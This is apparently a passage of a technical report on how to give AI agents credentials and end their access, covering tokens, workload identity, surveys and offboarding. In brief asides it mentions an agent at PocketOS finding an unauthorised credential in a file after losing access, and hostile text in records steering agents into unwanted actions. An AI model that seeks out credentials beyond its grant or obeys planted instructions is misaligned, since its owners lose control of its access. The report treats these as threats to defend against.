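An agent that borrows its user's identity needs no new account and can't exceed the user's rights, and disabling the user's account should end the agent's access. These are advantages for a coding assistant that works while its user watches. They depend on the agent having no other credential, though, and the agent at PocketOS found one in a file. A static key that an employee created may also keep working after the company disables her account.

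Running an agent under its user's identity gives it far more access than it needs. A sales manager may be able to approve discounts, read salaries and export the customer list, and an agent that corrects addresses under her name can do all of this too. Her company also can't tell from the log which of them acted. If a customer record disappears, it won't know whether to speak to the manager or repair the agent.

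A separate identity solves both problems but adds an account that needs an owner. If 1,000 employees each build three agents, the company has 3,000 more identities that can become orphaned. Strict registration rules can make this worse, because employees may avoid them by building agents where nobody will look. Surapani and colleagues recommend making the approved route easier than the unapproved one by letting employees register agents and get narrow credentials quickly.

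The case for a separate identity is stronger for agents that run unattended. A company can find and remove a surplus account later, but it can't add an agent's name to log entries that never recorded it. When an agent works for one person at a time, a delegated token is the best choice if the service supports it, because it keeps the agent within the user's limits and identifies the agent. If the service doesn't support delegated tokens, a borrowed identity is defensible for supervised work with few irreversible actions. A shared account is easy to set up but has no security advantage over the other three.

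### What companies report

The most detailed figures on these arrangements come from a January 2026 online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which Baron (2026) reports for the Cloud Security Alliance in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

Asked how their organisations usually represent an agent when it acts, 52% of respondents chose an application or workload identity, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% a human user's identity. Another 12% didn't know. The percentages total 174% because respondents could choose several answers. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

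Baron concludes that most agents borrow an identity, but the survey counted organisations, not agents. An organisation with 200 agents on dedicated identities and one on a shared account would appear in both categories. The workload category is also ambiguous because a workload identity may belong to one agent or to an application that runs several.

An agent can have its own identity without having its own permissions. Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's access typically depends on the agent's own permissions, while 23% said it depends on those of the person making the request and 25% on predefined rules. Setting up an agent's authentication can also take days. For a typical agent, 43% estimated between one and ten days, 17% less than a day and 7% more than ten days, while 32% didn't know. The setup time may explain why teams reuse an account that already works.

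In the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), only 32% of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The press release leaves out the word "very", so its 68% may include people who can usually tell the difference. 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, but only 25% agreed strongly. A company would learn more by trying to trace some actions than by asking staff whether they could.

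### Keys, tokens and workload identity

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft for the IETF, calls static keys an antipattern for agents, partly because they aren't tied to a particular program, don't identify the caller and are hard to replace. Companies keep using static keys because they are quick to set up and many older services accept nothing else.

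An OAuth access token is safer because it expires and has a limited scope. Many access tokens work for anyone who copies them, but a stricter kind also requires a private key that stays with the agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe a version in which the agent uses this key to sign details of each request, including its address and time. The signature doesn't help if a thief controls the agent's computer or if hostile text misleads the agent into making the request itself.

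Before it can get a token, an agent has to prove its identity to the authorization server. If it does this with a client secret, the company still has a static key to protect. Workload identity removes that key by identifying a running program from its surroundings. The best-established version is SPIFFE, an open specification for naming programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is the software most closely associated with it. It works as follows:

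1. An administrator registers the properties that the agent should have, such as its software image and cloud account.
2. When the agent starts, a SPIRE process on the same machine compares it with the registration.
3. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token containing the agent's name, and renews it automatically.

With SPIFFE, another program on the same machine can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it, and nobody has to store a secret in the agent's configuration. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE together with OAuth in production. However, the certificate doesn't show which user the agent is working for. SPIFFE also relies on a company controlling the machines its agents run on, so it suits production agents better than chatbots on a provider's platform.

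The language model itself shouldn't see any of these credentials. Kasselman and colleagues make this a firm requirement, because hostile text could cause the model to reveal a secret. The surrounding program can attach the credential after the model has chosen a call. A token vault goes further by storing the credential and either making the call itself or issuing a short-lived token for that call. The agent then holds only a reference, which can't be used as a password elsewhere. Hostile text can still make the agent use the reference, so a vault is better at preventing copying than misuse.

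### One request through two agents

Agents often pass part of a job to other agents, which makes it harder to keep track of the user and the limits of the request. Token exchange, a published IETF standard known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another with different permissions. Suppose a sales manager asks a coordinating agent to prepare a renewal offer, and it needs a research agent to look up the customer's past orders:

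1. Both agents start on the company's servers, and SPIRE issues each a certificate. The certificates prove which program is calling but give no access to the customer database.
2. The manager approves the coordinating agent's request for access. The authorization server issues a token that names her as the user and the coordinating agent as the program acting for her.
3. The coordinating agent sends this token back to the server with proof of the research agent's identity. It asks for a token that only allows the research agent to read this customer's record.
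4. The server checks that the request falls within the existing permissions. It issues a new token that names the manager and the research agent, and records the coordinating agent as the previous link in the chain.
5. The research agent reads the record. If a note in the order history tells it to change the customer's bank details, the database refuses because the token doesn't allow editing.

| Who is acting | Operations allowed | Records covered | Lifetime |
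|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, in her own session | Read, edit, delete, export | All customers | One working day |
| Coordinating agent | Read, edit | All customers | 15 minutes |
| Research agent | Read | One customer | 5 minutes |

The narrowing depends on how the company sets up its systems. An ordinary scope can't limit access to one customer, so the last row needs an OAuth extension for detailed requests and a database that enforces those details. The authorization server must also refuse any exchange that would widen the permissions.

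If the coordinating agent forwarded its own token to the research agent to save time, the research agent could edit every customer's record, and the log would attribute those edits to the coordinating agent. Kasselman and colleagues warn against the same shortcut, where a tool passes an agent's token to another service.

Each exchange takes an extra call to the authorization server, which can slow down a large group of agents. Two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, avoid this by letting the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. However, South finds no clear way to cancel all the restricted copies at once if the manager withdraws her approval after agents have passed them on. A company that expects to revoke access quickly should probably accept the slower exchange.

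The chain often breaks at the connection to an outside service. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), authorization covers the connection between the agent and the server that offers the tools. That server needs its own access to Salesforce or GitHub, and according to South, developers in October 2025 often used custom solutions for this step. If the server uses one account for everyone, Salesforce's log shows only that account, even if the earlier tokens named the manager. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can also use every tool there without a separate check for each one.

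Chains that cross company boundaries are even harder because the companies use different authorization servers and may define scopes differently. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service verify the whole chain. The example above is realistic within one company but may not work with a supplier's agents.

### How long a stolen credential works

If a company replaces a credential at regular intervals and a thief copies it at a random moment, the copy works for half an interval on average. A copied key works for an average of 45 days if the company replaces it every 90 days, while a copied 15-minute token works for an average of 7.5 minutes, which is 8,640 times shorter. These averages hold if nobody notices the theft and the old credential stops working as soon as the company replaces it.

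Replacing keys every 90 days does little to stop a thief who uses a stolen key right away. The attackers in the Klue breach copied data for almost 24 hours. If a key is stolen at a random point in its 90 days, replacement has only about a 1% chance of interrupting a theft that lasts a day. Replacement works much better against keys that leaked long ago. A key that leaked into public code in 2022 would have been useless by 2026 if its owner had replaced it even once and revoked the old one.

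A stolen token can do damage even if it is short-lived. At the speed of the Klue scripts, a thief who had a token for 7.5 minutes could make about 500 queries and copy up to a million records, at 2,000 records per query. South suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. A token that allowed only 20 such queries could return at most 40,000 records, however fast the thief worked.

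### Why a forgotten agent can still get new tokens

The 7.5-minute average applies to a thief who has only an access token. Suppose the manager forgets an agent after its last run in spring. Its access token expires within 15 minutes, but anyone who finds its refresh token in autumn may still be able to use it to get new access tokens. How long the agent is exposed depends on the longest-lived credential that can produce new tokens.

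| What the thief has | What it can produce | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Usually nothing further | Expiry |
| Refresh token | New access tokens under the same grant | Revoking the grant, or the refresh token's own expiry |
| Service account's static key | New tokens for that account | Revoking the key |
| Control of a registered agent's machine | New certificates, and any tokens they can obtain | Removing the agent's registration and regaining control of the machine |

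Workload identity can make dormancy less visible because nobody has to renew credentials by hand. An abandoned agent on a running server gets a new certificate every time the old one expires. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. That works for a stolen certificate, which soon expires, but SPIRE can keep issuing new ones until the agent's registration is removed. Removing it is part of deprovisioning, which the next section covers.

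A company can instead make renewal depend on whether anyone still needs the agent. Where the authorization server allows it, an administrator can set refresh tokens to expire after a period without use. A 100-day limit would cut off an agent that nobody has run for six months but not one that runs every quarter. Kasselman and colleagues also allow for checks each time a system renews an agent's credentials. A company could use such a check to refuse renewal when the agent's recorded owner no longer works there. The two work best together because the inactivity limit alone would not stop an agent that still runs every night after its owner has left.

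### How often companies replace credentials

Many companies still rely on replacing keys, but 92% of organisations fail to replace most of their non-human credentials on a 90-day cycle, according to SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026). SANS, a security training organisation, drew 85% of its respondents from the United States, and its sponsors had no role in designing the survey.

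The more detailed results don't support the 92% claim as worded. Greene (2026) reports in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* that 8% of organisations replace more than three-quarters of these credentials every 90 days and 59% replace fewer than half. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* adds that 15% didn't know, and puts the sample at over 500 security professionals. The 92% figure covers everyone outside the top 8%, so it includes the remaining 18% or so, who presumably replace between half and three-quarters of their credentials, which is a majority. The firmer finding is that at least 59% replace fewer than half.

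The SANS figures cover service accounts and keys of all kinds. For AI agents, 37% of respondents in Baron's survey reported replacing or refreshing credentials at least weekly, 21% monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never, while 33% didn't know. Agents may have a better record than older programs because more of them use short-lived tokens, but the surveys had different respondents and questions.

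Infosecurity Magazine attributes the failure to replace credentials to fear of breaking service accounts. The fear is reasonable if several programs share a key, since revoking it stops all of them. An administrator can reduce the risk by creating a second key, moving each known program to it, and checking when the old key was last used. If the old key is still in use after the move, the inventory is missing a program, which the administrator can find before revoking the key.

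### Standards, drafts and products

Published standards cover an agent that works for one person inside one company. Harder cases depend on draft standards, which can change or expire, and on vendors' own products.

| | Status late in 2026 | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and token exchange | Published IETF standards | Limited access on a user's behalf, and narrower tokens for further steps |
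| SPIFFE | Published open specification, in production use | Identity for running programs within infrastructure that a company controls |
| MCP authorization | Published specification that builds on an IETF draft | Access from an agent to a tool server |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF draft | A stricter, updated version of OAuth 2.0 |
| Agent authentication and authorization | IETF working-group draft | A guide to combining existing standards for agents |
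| OpenID Foundation paper | Recommendations | A survey of current methods and unsolved problems |
| NIST's agent identity work | Concept paper and standards initiative | Priorities for later guidance |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Okta's equivalent | Commercial products | Registration, approval and auditing of agents |

South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent acts promptly for one user within one organisation, but less well when it acts hours later, crosses into another organisation or serves several people at once. For delayed work, he recommends CIBA, a published OpenID method that sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent waits or continues with other tasks. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep up with highly autonomous agents, and the earlier evidence of people approving requests without reading them supports their doubt.

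MCP's original design had no authentication. Otsuka and colleagues date its support for OAuth 2.1 to January 2026, but South wrote in October 2025 that the community had already settled on OAuth 2.1, so the support probably came earlier. OAuth 2.1 itself was still unfinished late in 2026, since the IETF's OAuth working group planned to submit it for approval that December. MCP has also let programs register themselves automatically, which can leave a server with many clients and no record of who is responsible for them. One proposed remedy is for each client to publish its details at a fixed web address that the server can check.

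The IETF group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 had replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it. Otsuka and colleagues criticised an early version for leaving its security section blank. The July version fills that section mainly by referring to the security advice in the standards it combines.

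According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), participant George Fletcher used Claude to search for drafts about agents and delegation and counted 32 from the previous six months. Seven concerned delegation itself, and several unrelated proposals used the same abbreviation. He argued that agents need a richer way to express delegation than the current fields for a user and an acting program.

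Participants disagreed about whether OAuth can provide it. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, said that OAuth lacks the right foundation and promoted a new protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments at the time. Kasselman distinguished short-term fixes to existing OAuth systems from infrastructure changes that could take nearly a decade. IETF's *WG Review*, a proposed charter for the OAuth group, allows either approach by listing both new mechanisms and extensions for agents that act across organisations.

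The work at NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. Otsuka and colleagues describe a February 2026 concept paper that covers agent authentication, authorization, proof of who acted, prompt injection and governance, but gives no implementation instructions. A related NIST initiative on agent standards began the same month.

Products fill some of the gaps sooner, but South warns that agents registered in one vendor's system may not be recognised in another's. A company that buys such a product should check that it can export each agent's owner, permissions and history. For new agents within its own systems, the company can build on OAuth 2.0, token exchange and SPIFFE without waiting for the drafts.

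### Tracing an action to its grant

A reviewer can test the arrangement by picking a logged action, such as a refund or a deleted record, and trying to name the agent that performed it, the user it acted for and the grant that allowed it. The log should come from the system where the action took place, because the agent's own log would leave out anything a thief did with a copied credential. If a schedule started the agent, there may be no user, in which case the reviewer should name the agent's owner.

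Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual IETF draft, observe that existing logs often record isolated events without linking them to the delegation behind them. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum that an audit record needs:

- the agent, and the user or system it acted for
- the resource, the requested action and the authorization decision
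- the time, and an identifier that links related requests
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or other remedy, and its cause

They also advise logging an identifier or fingerprint of the token instead of the token itself, since anyone who can read the log could use any working token in it.

The detail missing from a log usually indicates what needs fixing. If a reviewer can identify only an account, the account is probably shared, and the agent needs its own identity. If the log shows the user but not the agent, the agent is acting under the user's identity. If it shows both but not the grant, the system probably isn't recording token identifiers. These gaps also make misuse harder to detect, as a later section explains.

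If a reviewer can trace all of 60 randomly chosen agent actions, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such actions are traceable. But the company can't draw a random sample of agent actions if some of them appear in the logs under employees' names. Instead, the reviewer can have test agents perform a few harmless actions under each arrangement and ask a colleague who doesn't know the details to find them in the logs. The reviewer then revokes the grant the colleague identified, waits for the current access token to expire, and has the agent repeat the action. If it still succeeds, either the colleague named the wrong grant or the agent has another credential.

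## Ending access when an owner leaves or an agent is retired

Somebody must end an agent's access when its work is over or its owner leaves, whatever type of credential it has. When an employee leaves a company, the personnel department records the last day and the IT department disables the account. But personnel records don't list agents, so this routine may miss an agent the employee built. Veza (2025) similarly contrasts people, who go through offboarding, with non-human identities, which typically persist until somebody decommissions them.

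### Why permissions outlast their owners

Organisations are often late to end access even for human employees who leave. *Biggest cyber threat coming from inside the house* (Horton, 2026) reports a survey by the identity-security vendor SailPoint in which 77% of UK organisations did not deactivate leavers' logins immediately. "Immediately" is a strict standard, since a company that waits until the next morning also fails it.

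Even an IT department that acts promptly can't end all access from one place, because each service keeps the record of the grants it accepted. Many companies use SCIM, a standard through which an identity provider tells other services to add or remove accounts. WorkOS, which sells software for such connections, explains that removing an account this way doesn't cancel the sessions and tokens a service has already issued, so the service has to cancel them itself. API keys are the hardest case because services often don't link them to the person's SCIM record.

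Deleting an agent doesn't revoke its key either, so any copy stored elsewhere will still work.

Administrators also hesitate to remove access because they don't know what will break. Okta's *Application Functionality Breaks When an Admin is Deactivated* explains that an API token has the permissions and status of the administrator who created it, so deactivating that administrator can stop an application. In *Consequences of deactivating an admin user, owner of shared objects*, a post on a forum for Adobe's software, sebastiendesautel (2025) describes keeping old administrators' accounts active because earlier deactivations had caused problems with reports and calendars.

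One way to avoid such failures is to run jobs under an account that doesn't belong to a person. SAP recommends a dedicated system user so that scheduled reports and integrations continue after an employee's termination. This is sensible for a report the company needs, but because the job no longer fails when its owner leaves, its credential can become orphaned without anyone noticing.

Many companies accept the second risk. Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption* cites a survey by Delinea, another identity-security vendor. In that survey, 74% of organisations considered standing access for non-human identities and agents necessary to meet uptime expectations, and 59% said they lacked a viable alternative. These are respondents' opinions, and some respondents may never have tried an alternative.

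### Former employees in Veza's data

Help Net Security reports that Veza found 78,000 former employees whose credentials were still active. Veza also found that 38% of the identities marked inactive in personnel systems still had permissions in core business applications. Separately, it found that 38% of accounts were dormant, meaning they had no recent activity, whether or not the person had left.

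The two findings about leavers involve different degrees of risk. A former employee with an active credential may be able to log in. A former employee who still has permissions in an application may be unable to use them if the company has disabled every login to it, but an administrator could make them usable again by mistakenly reactivating the account.

Veza drew the data from large enterprises in sectors such as finance, healthcare, technology and retail, and from the public sector, so the rates may not apply to smaller companies. The figures also cover people's accounts, not the agents they left behind. They are evidence that companies often fail to finish offboarding even when a personnel record triggers it.

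### One departure

Suppose an analyst has an agent that processes signed contracts, and she leaves the company on a Friday. A signing service starts the agent by sending a message to a web address. The agent opens each contract in the company's document system through the analyst's login session and updates the customer's record in HubSpot, a customer database, through an OAuth grant she approved. It copies the contract to Amazon's cloud, AWS, using a static key for a service account that three other programs also use. Finally, it corrects a price list on GitHub using her personal token.

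At 17:00 the IT department disables her account in Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity provider.

| What the agent relies on | Effect of disabling her account | When it stops without further action | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login session | No new tokens from Entra | Within about an hour, or when the document system's own session expires | Ending the session in the document system |
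| OAuth grant to HubSpot | None | It doesn't, because the agent can keep renewing its access | Uninstalling the integration |
| Static key for the shared AWS account | None | Never | Deactivating the key |
| Personal GitHub token | None, unless the change also removes her from the company's GitHub organisation | On its expiry date, if it has one, or after a year without use | Removing her from the company's GitHub enterprise, or deleting the token |
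| Web address | Usually none | Never | Removing the address |

Access tokens from Entra last an hour by default, according to Microsoft, so one issued at 16:50 would work until 17:50. Many web applications also create their own session after a login, which Entra can't directly cancel. If the document system's sessions last a week and the system never checks back with Entra, the agent could open contracts for several more days. An automatic provisioning service, which typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, can notify the application, but the application must be set up to end the session when it gets the notice.

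In *OAuth 2.0 Access / Refresh Token*, an undated thread on HubSpot's forum, a developer deletes a user and finds that the OAuth tokens that user authorised still work. The reply explains that one user's approval installs an integration for the whole account, and that only uninstalling it invalidates the tokens. A HubSpot guide describes the same account-wide design. The access token expires after 30 minutes, according to HubSpot's *Manage OAuth access tokens with the 2026-03 API*, but the agent can use its refresh token to get another.

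The result would probably differ if the company used Salesforce, where this kind of grant can end with the employee's account. Nango's *Salesforce OAuth refresh token invalid_grant*, a guide from a vendor of integration software, lists the user's deactivation among the reasons Salesforce refuses to renew a token. *Error generating document Agency Standard Order Form V1.0* describes such a case at a customer of the document company Docusign. After the customer deactivated an administrator, its staff could no longer generate an order form, and the error message gave the reason as "inactive user".

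AWS does not link the shared static key to the analyst. In *Auto deactivation of access key and secret access key*, a customer asks how to deactivate a former employee's key automatically and learns that deleting the AWS user also deletes its credentials. That works for a personal account, but here it would stop the other three programs that use the key. If the analyst kept a copy, she could still use it while it remains active.

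Whether the GitHub token still works after the analyst leaves depends on how the company manages GitHub accounts. If it uses single sign-on without SCIM, a token that she authorised keeps working after her session ends, according to GitHub's *About SCIM for organizations*. An Okta customer observed this in a test described in *GitHub organisation user deprovisioning without provisioning*. If the company removes her from its GitHub enterprise, the token can no longer reach company resources, but GitHub's *How should I offboard users?* notes that access returns if somebody adds her back. Companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts directly can use hard deprovisioning, which deletes the tokens and keys, according to GitHub's *Deprovisioning and reinstating users*.

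SCIM can also fail when someone leaves. GitHub's SCIM integration for organisations runs through an OAuth application that a particular user authorised, and it stops working if that user leaves. GitHub recommends using a dedicated account for this purpose, which then needs its own owner.

The signing service will keep sending messages to the web address, and the agent will keep starting if its host doesn't depend on the analyst's account. Some platforms stop a user's scheduled jobs after the user leaves. Oracle's *What happens to processes scheduled by a user who is no longer* explains that an inactive user's recurring processes won't run.

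By the following week the agent may be unable to open contracts but still able to change customer records, cloud storage and the price list. That could leave records half updated. The agent might also respond to the failed login by looking for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### Sessions, tokens, grants and identities

Ending a session forces a user or program to log in again. Revoking a token makes that token unusable, while revoking a grant withdraws the permission used to issue new tokens. Only deprovisioning also removes the identity. Administrators can easily do one of these and believe they have done another.

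HubSpot lets a program delete a refresh token through an older interface, but warns that this leaves existing access tokens working and doesn't uninstall the application or stop data from moving between it and HubSpot. When a user of Atlassian's project-tracking software is deactivated, the service refuses her API tokens but doesn't revoke them, according to Atlassian's *Provide an option to decide if users should have their API tokens*. The tokens are harmless while the account stays inactive, but her access hasn't been fully removed.

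Some access tokens are hard to revoke because they are self-contained. The token includes its permissions and expiry time, and the authorization server signs it. A service can check the signature without contacting the server, which saves time on every request, but it will then keep accepting a withdrawn token until the token expires. If the service instead checks each token with the server, tokens can be revoked quickly, but each check requires an extra call.

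*Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that Microsoft 365 access tokens can't be revoked. Microsoft describes an exception called continuous access evaluation, in which a supporting application is notified in near real time that an account has been disabled and stops accepting that account's tokens. A company should find out which of its applications support this before relying on it.

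RFC 7009, which the IETF published in 2013, defines the standard way for a program to give up an OAuth token. The program sends the token to a designated address on the authorization server and proves its identity if it has a client secret. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, then revokes it. When the server revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant if it can.

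Under RFC 7009, only the program that received a token can have it revoked, so an administrator normally has to use the service's settings page instead. The server also reports success if the token was already invalid, so a mistyped token produces the same response as a real one. For several types of token, GitHub lets anyone who has the token's value submit it for revocation without logging in, which helps when a stranger finds a leaked token.

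### Credentials the agent created

An agent with enough permission can create credentials that outlive its own. For example, a GitHub deploy key gives a server access to one repository and belongs to that repository instead of a person. In *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy* (2024), GitHub acknowledged that deploy keys are hard to track because they have no timed expiry.

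What happens to a deploy key depends on how the agent created it. The table follows GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys*.

| Credential the agent used to create the key | What the administrator does | Does the deploy key survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token | Deletes the token | No |
| Personal access token | Regenerates the token | Yes |
| OAuth app's token | Revokes the token | No |
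| GitHub App's user token | Revokes the token | Yes |
| GitHub App's installation token | Uninstalls or deletes the app | Yes |

Regenerating a leaked token does not remove a deploy key that a thief has already created with it. GitHub recommends GitHub Apps as a more secure replacement for deploy keys, but any deploy key that an app creates remains after the company uninstalls the app. An employee's SSH keys, another way of logging in, also still work after an organisation's owner revokes the fine-grained token used to create them.

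Before revoking the analyst's token, an administrator should therefore list the deploy keys in every repository the token could administer. GitHub records who added each key and when it was last used. The administrator should also look for other agents that the analyst's agent set up, since these may have their own credentials, which retiring the original agent won't remove.

### The routine procedure

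In a planned retirement, the company can take reversible steps before permanent ones. Few companies seem to have a written procedure, since only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 professionals had a formal process for decommissioning agents. For the analyst's agent, the procedure could run as follows:

1. **Name a successor or retire the agent.** Her manager decides this before her last day, while she can still explain what the agent does.
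2. **Disable the triggers.** The administrator turns off the web address and any schedule, so that the agent can't start with only some of its credentials.
3. **Suspend the agent's access.** The administrator stops the agent and disables the credentials that the service allows someone to re-enable. AWS, for example, lets an administrator deactivate a key and activate it again later. Here the other three programs need a new key first.
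4. **Watch for breakage.** The departments in the inventory know whom to tell if something stops working.
5. **Revoke the credentials and grants.** The administrator uninstalls the HubSpot integration and deletes the GitHub token and any deploy keys the agent created.
6. **Delete what remains.** This includes the agent's configuration, any service account that only it used, and any registration through which it could get new certificates.
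7. **Verify.** Somebody tries each old credential, as described below.

If the company keeps the agent, the new owner should approve new connections before the old ones stop. Changing only the owner's name in the inventory leaves the agent running on the former owner's credentials. In *Admin deactivation*, a 2026 forum thread, Adobe's support staff advise listing everything a departing administrator owns, transferring it and replacing the administrator's API keys before deactivating the account.

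Some platforms make a handover awkward. Okta's *The Impact of Deactivating a User That Authored a Workflow* explains that an administrator can't change the author of an automated workflow but can duplicate it, and whoever is logged in becomes the author of the copy. If the departing author also authorised the workflow's connection to Okta, deactivating their account revokes that connection's tokens, and an administrator has to reauthorise the connection.

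Step 6 can also leave items behind. An administrator who deletes an AWS user from the command line must delete the items attached to that user by hand, whereas the web console deletes them automatically. A retirement script should therefore list each item it must remove.

### Immediate deletion or a quarantine

Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts* advises disabling a service account if nobody is sure whether a program still uses it. Another Google Cloud page suggests disabling the account, waiting at least 24 hours and deleting it if nothing goes wrong. An administrator may be able to restore the account within 30 days of deletion, but not later.

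A 24-hour wait is long enough for an agent that runs nightly but far too short for one that runs quarterly. The table is based on the assumption that retirement begins at a random point in the agent's schedule. Its last column adds Google's 30-day recovery period to the 24-hour wait.

| Agent runs | Chance that a run falls within 24 hours | Chance that a run falls within 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 100% | 100% |
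| Weekly | 14% | 100% |
| Monthly | About 3% | 100% |
| Quarterly | About 1% | About 34% |

Even if a run falls within the quarantine, someone must notice that it failed. The quarantine should therefore last at least one full cycle of the agent's work, plus time for people to report a problem, or about 100 days for an agent that runs quarterly.

A long quarantine adds little risk if the credentials are disabled, because a thief can't use them. Someone with administrative rights could still turn them back on, by mistake or as part of an attack, so a company should set an end date for each quarantine and alert the security team if anyone re-enables a credential. Labeling an agent as retired without disabling its keys doesn't provide this protection, because a thief could still use them.

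Immediate deletion is better when there is no work to interrupt, as with an old chatbot that nobody has ever used. Some credentials can't be quarantined because the service offers only permanent revocation. The company can instead stop the agent for a full cycle before revoking the credential, but any stolen copy will keep working until then. If the credential gives broad access, revoking it immediately may be less risky, even if that could cause an outage.

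### The emergency order

When somebody may have stolen a credential, the company can't wait to find out what breaks. Its first concern is whatever the thief could use to get more credentials:

1. **Block new credentials.** Disable the identity, stop the agent if the attacker may control it, and remove any permission to create keys or approve applications.
2. **Revoke refresh tokens, grants and static keys.** Include every credential the agent could read, since the thief may have copied those too.
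3. **End open sessions at each service.** If a service can't cancel an access token, block the account there or wait for the token to expire.
4. **Search for new credentials.** Look for keys, accounts and grants created since the earliest suspected date, and revoke those nobody can explain.
5. **Test the old credentials, then issue new ones.** Restart the agent only after fixing the way the thief got in.

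CISA similarly advises organisations to issue new certificates for their federation server, which confirms users' identities when they log in, before revoking Microsoft 365 refresh tokens. Otherwise, an intruder with the old certificate could presumably pose as a user and obtain new tokens after the revocation.

Revocation may also take a moment to work. NHIMG's *What breaks when AWS access keys are deleted during an active compromise?* explains that AWS doesn't apply such changes everywhere at once, so an attacker may have time to use a just-deleted key to create a replacement. The search in step 4 therefore has to cover the minutes after revocation as well as the period before it. Ending sessions separately matters because revoking an integration may leave its open sessions running, as Huntress warned after the Klue breach.

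The company should disable the compromised account before deleting it, so investigators can still examine its permissions and history. It should also copy the relevant logs early, because the attacker may try to remove them.

GitHub offers large companies emergency controls that can revoke authorisations or delete credentials for one person, one type of credential or everyone. GitHub warns that using them across the company is likely to break automations and that restoring the original setup could take months. The bulk actions also don't affect deploy keys or the tokens that installed GitHub Apps use. In the analyst's case, deleting every user's token would leave in place a deploy key that her agent had created with a GitHub App. It is usually better to use the narrowest control that covers the stolen credential, unless the company can't tell which credentials the thief has.

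Companies are often slow to respond when a credential leaks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 24% of surveyed organisations took more than a day to replace or revoke a possibly exposed credential, and 30% took more than a day to assess a serious leak. Oasis Security, which sells security for non-human identities, commissioned the survey. A response that took more than a day would not have stopped the theft at Klue. The alliance recommends deciding beforehand who may revoke each credential and approving automatic revocation when the evidence of a leak is strong.

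### What existing rules require

Control AC-2 in NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, requires organisations to assign account managers and notify them when users leave or an account is no longer needed. It also requires a process for changing the credentials of a shared account when someone leaves the group that uses it. An additional control, AC-2(3), requires organisations to disable accounts that have expired, no longer have an associated user, violate policy or have been inactive for a period the organisation chooses.

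AC-2's examples of account types include service and system accounts, so it covers an agent with its own account. It covers OAuth grants and API keys less well, because they may not appear in any list of accounts. A company could disable the analyst's account on time, pass a review of its account records and still leave her HubSpot grant in place.

PCI DSS 4, the payment card industry's standard, applies to systems that handle card data or could affect its security. It requires companies to revoke departing users' access immediately and to remove or disable inactive user accounts within 90 days. For accounts that systems and applications use, it requires least privilege and periodic reviews, but each company sets the review interval through its own risk analysis. The 90-day rule refers to user accounts, so a company might reasonably decide that it doesn't cover an agent's service account.

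The requirement in AC-2(3) to disable accounts without an associated user is more useful for orphaned agents that still run, provided the company treats an agent's owner as that user. A company can make this explicit in a policy that applies the account rules to keys and grants as well, and counts an agent as ownerless from the day its owner leaves.

### Expiry, renewal and sponsors

Expiry dates end access without anybody having to remember the agent. Creators of GitHub's fine-grained tokens can set an expiry of up to a year or choose no expiry. GitHub also revokes personal tokens that go unused for a year. That would eventually remove a token the analyst had tried once and forgotten, but not the one her contract agent was still using.

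An expiry date can also stop an agent the company needs, so people have a reason to choose the longest period available. The usual compromise is renewal, where the owner periodically confirms that the agent is still needed. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends expiry dates, a written justification for each renewal and an owning team for every token. A team is less likely to disappear than one person, but each member may assume that somebody else is checking unless one of them is named to do it.

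Some products record who is accountable for each agent. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an agent has a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and lifetime without necessarily administering it. If the sponsor leaves, the system can transfer the role to the sponsor's manager. The agent then still has a sponsor, but the manager may not know what it does or that she is now responsible for it. A safer rule would treat the transfer as temporary and suspend the agent if the manager doesn't accept the role within, say, 30 days.

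Renewal can become a formality, as permission prompts often do, although owners may take more care because renewals are much less frequent. With quarterly renewals, an employee with three agents makes 12 decisions a year, but a platform team with 200 agents makes 800, or about three every working day, and would probably start approving them in batches.

If an owner doesn't reply to a renewal request, the company should suspend the agent instead of renewing it. The request form should show when the agent last ran, what it can access and which permissions it hasn't used. It should also ask for something that takes a little thought, such as the name of a colleague who used the agent's output in the past quarter. Sending requests less often for agents with little access would leave more attention for those that can delete records or create accounts.

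A company can check whether owners read renewal requests by assigning them a few harmless test agents that have no job. If owners renew most of these, the company can't rely on renewal to find abandoned agents and needs another method, such as asking the people who supposedly use an agent's output. In a survey by the security vendor Sophos, only 34% of organisations regularly audited or replaced the credentials of service accounts and other non-human identities.

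### Testing whether access has ended

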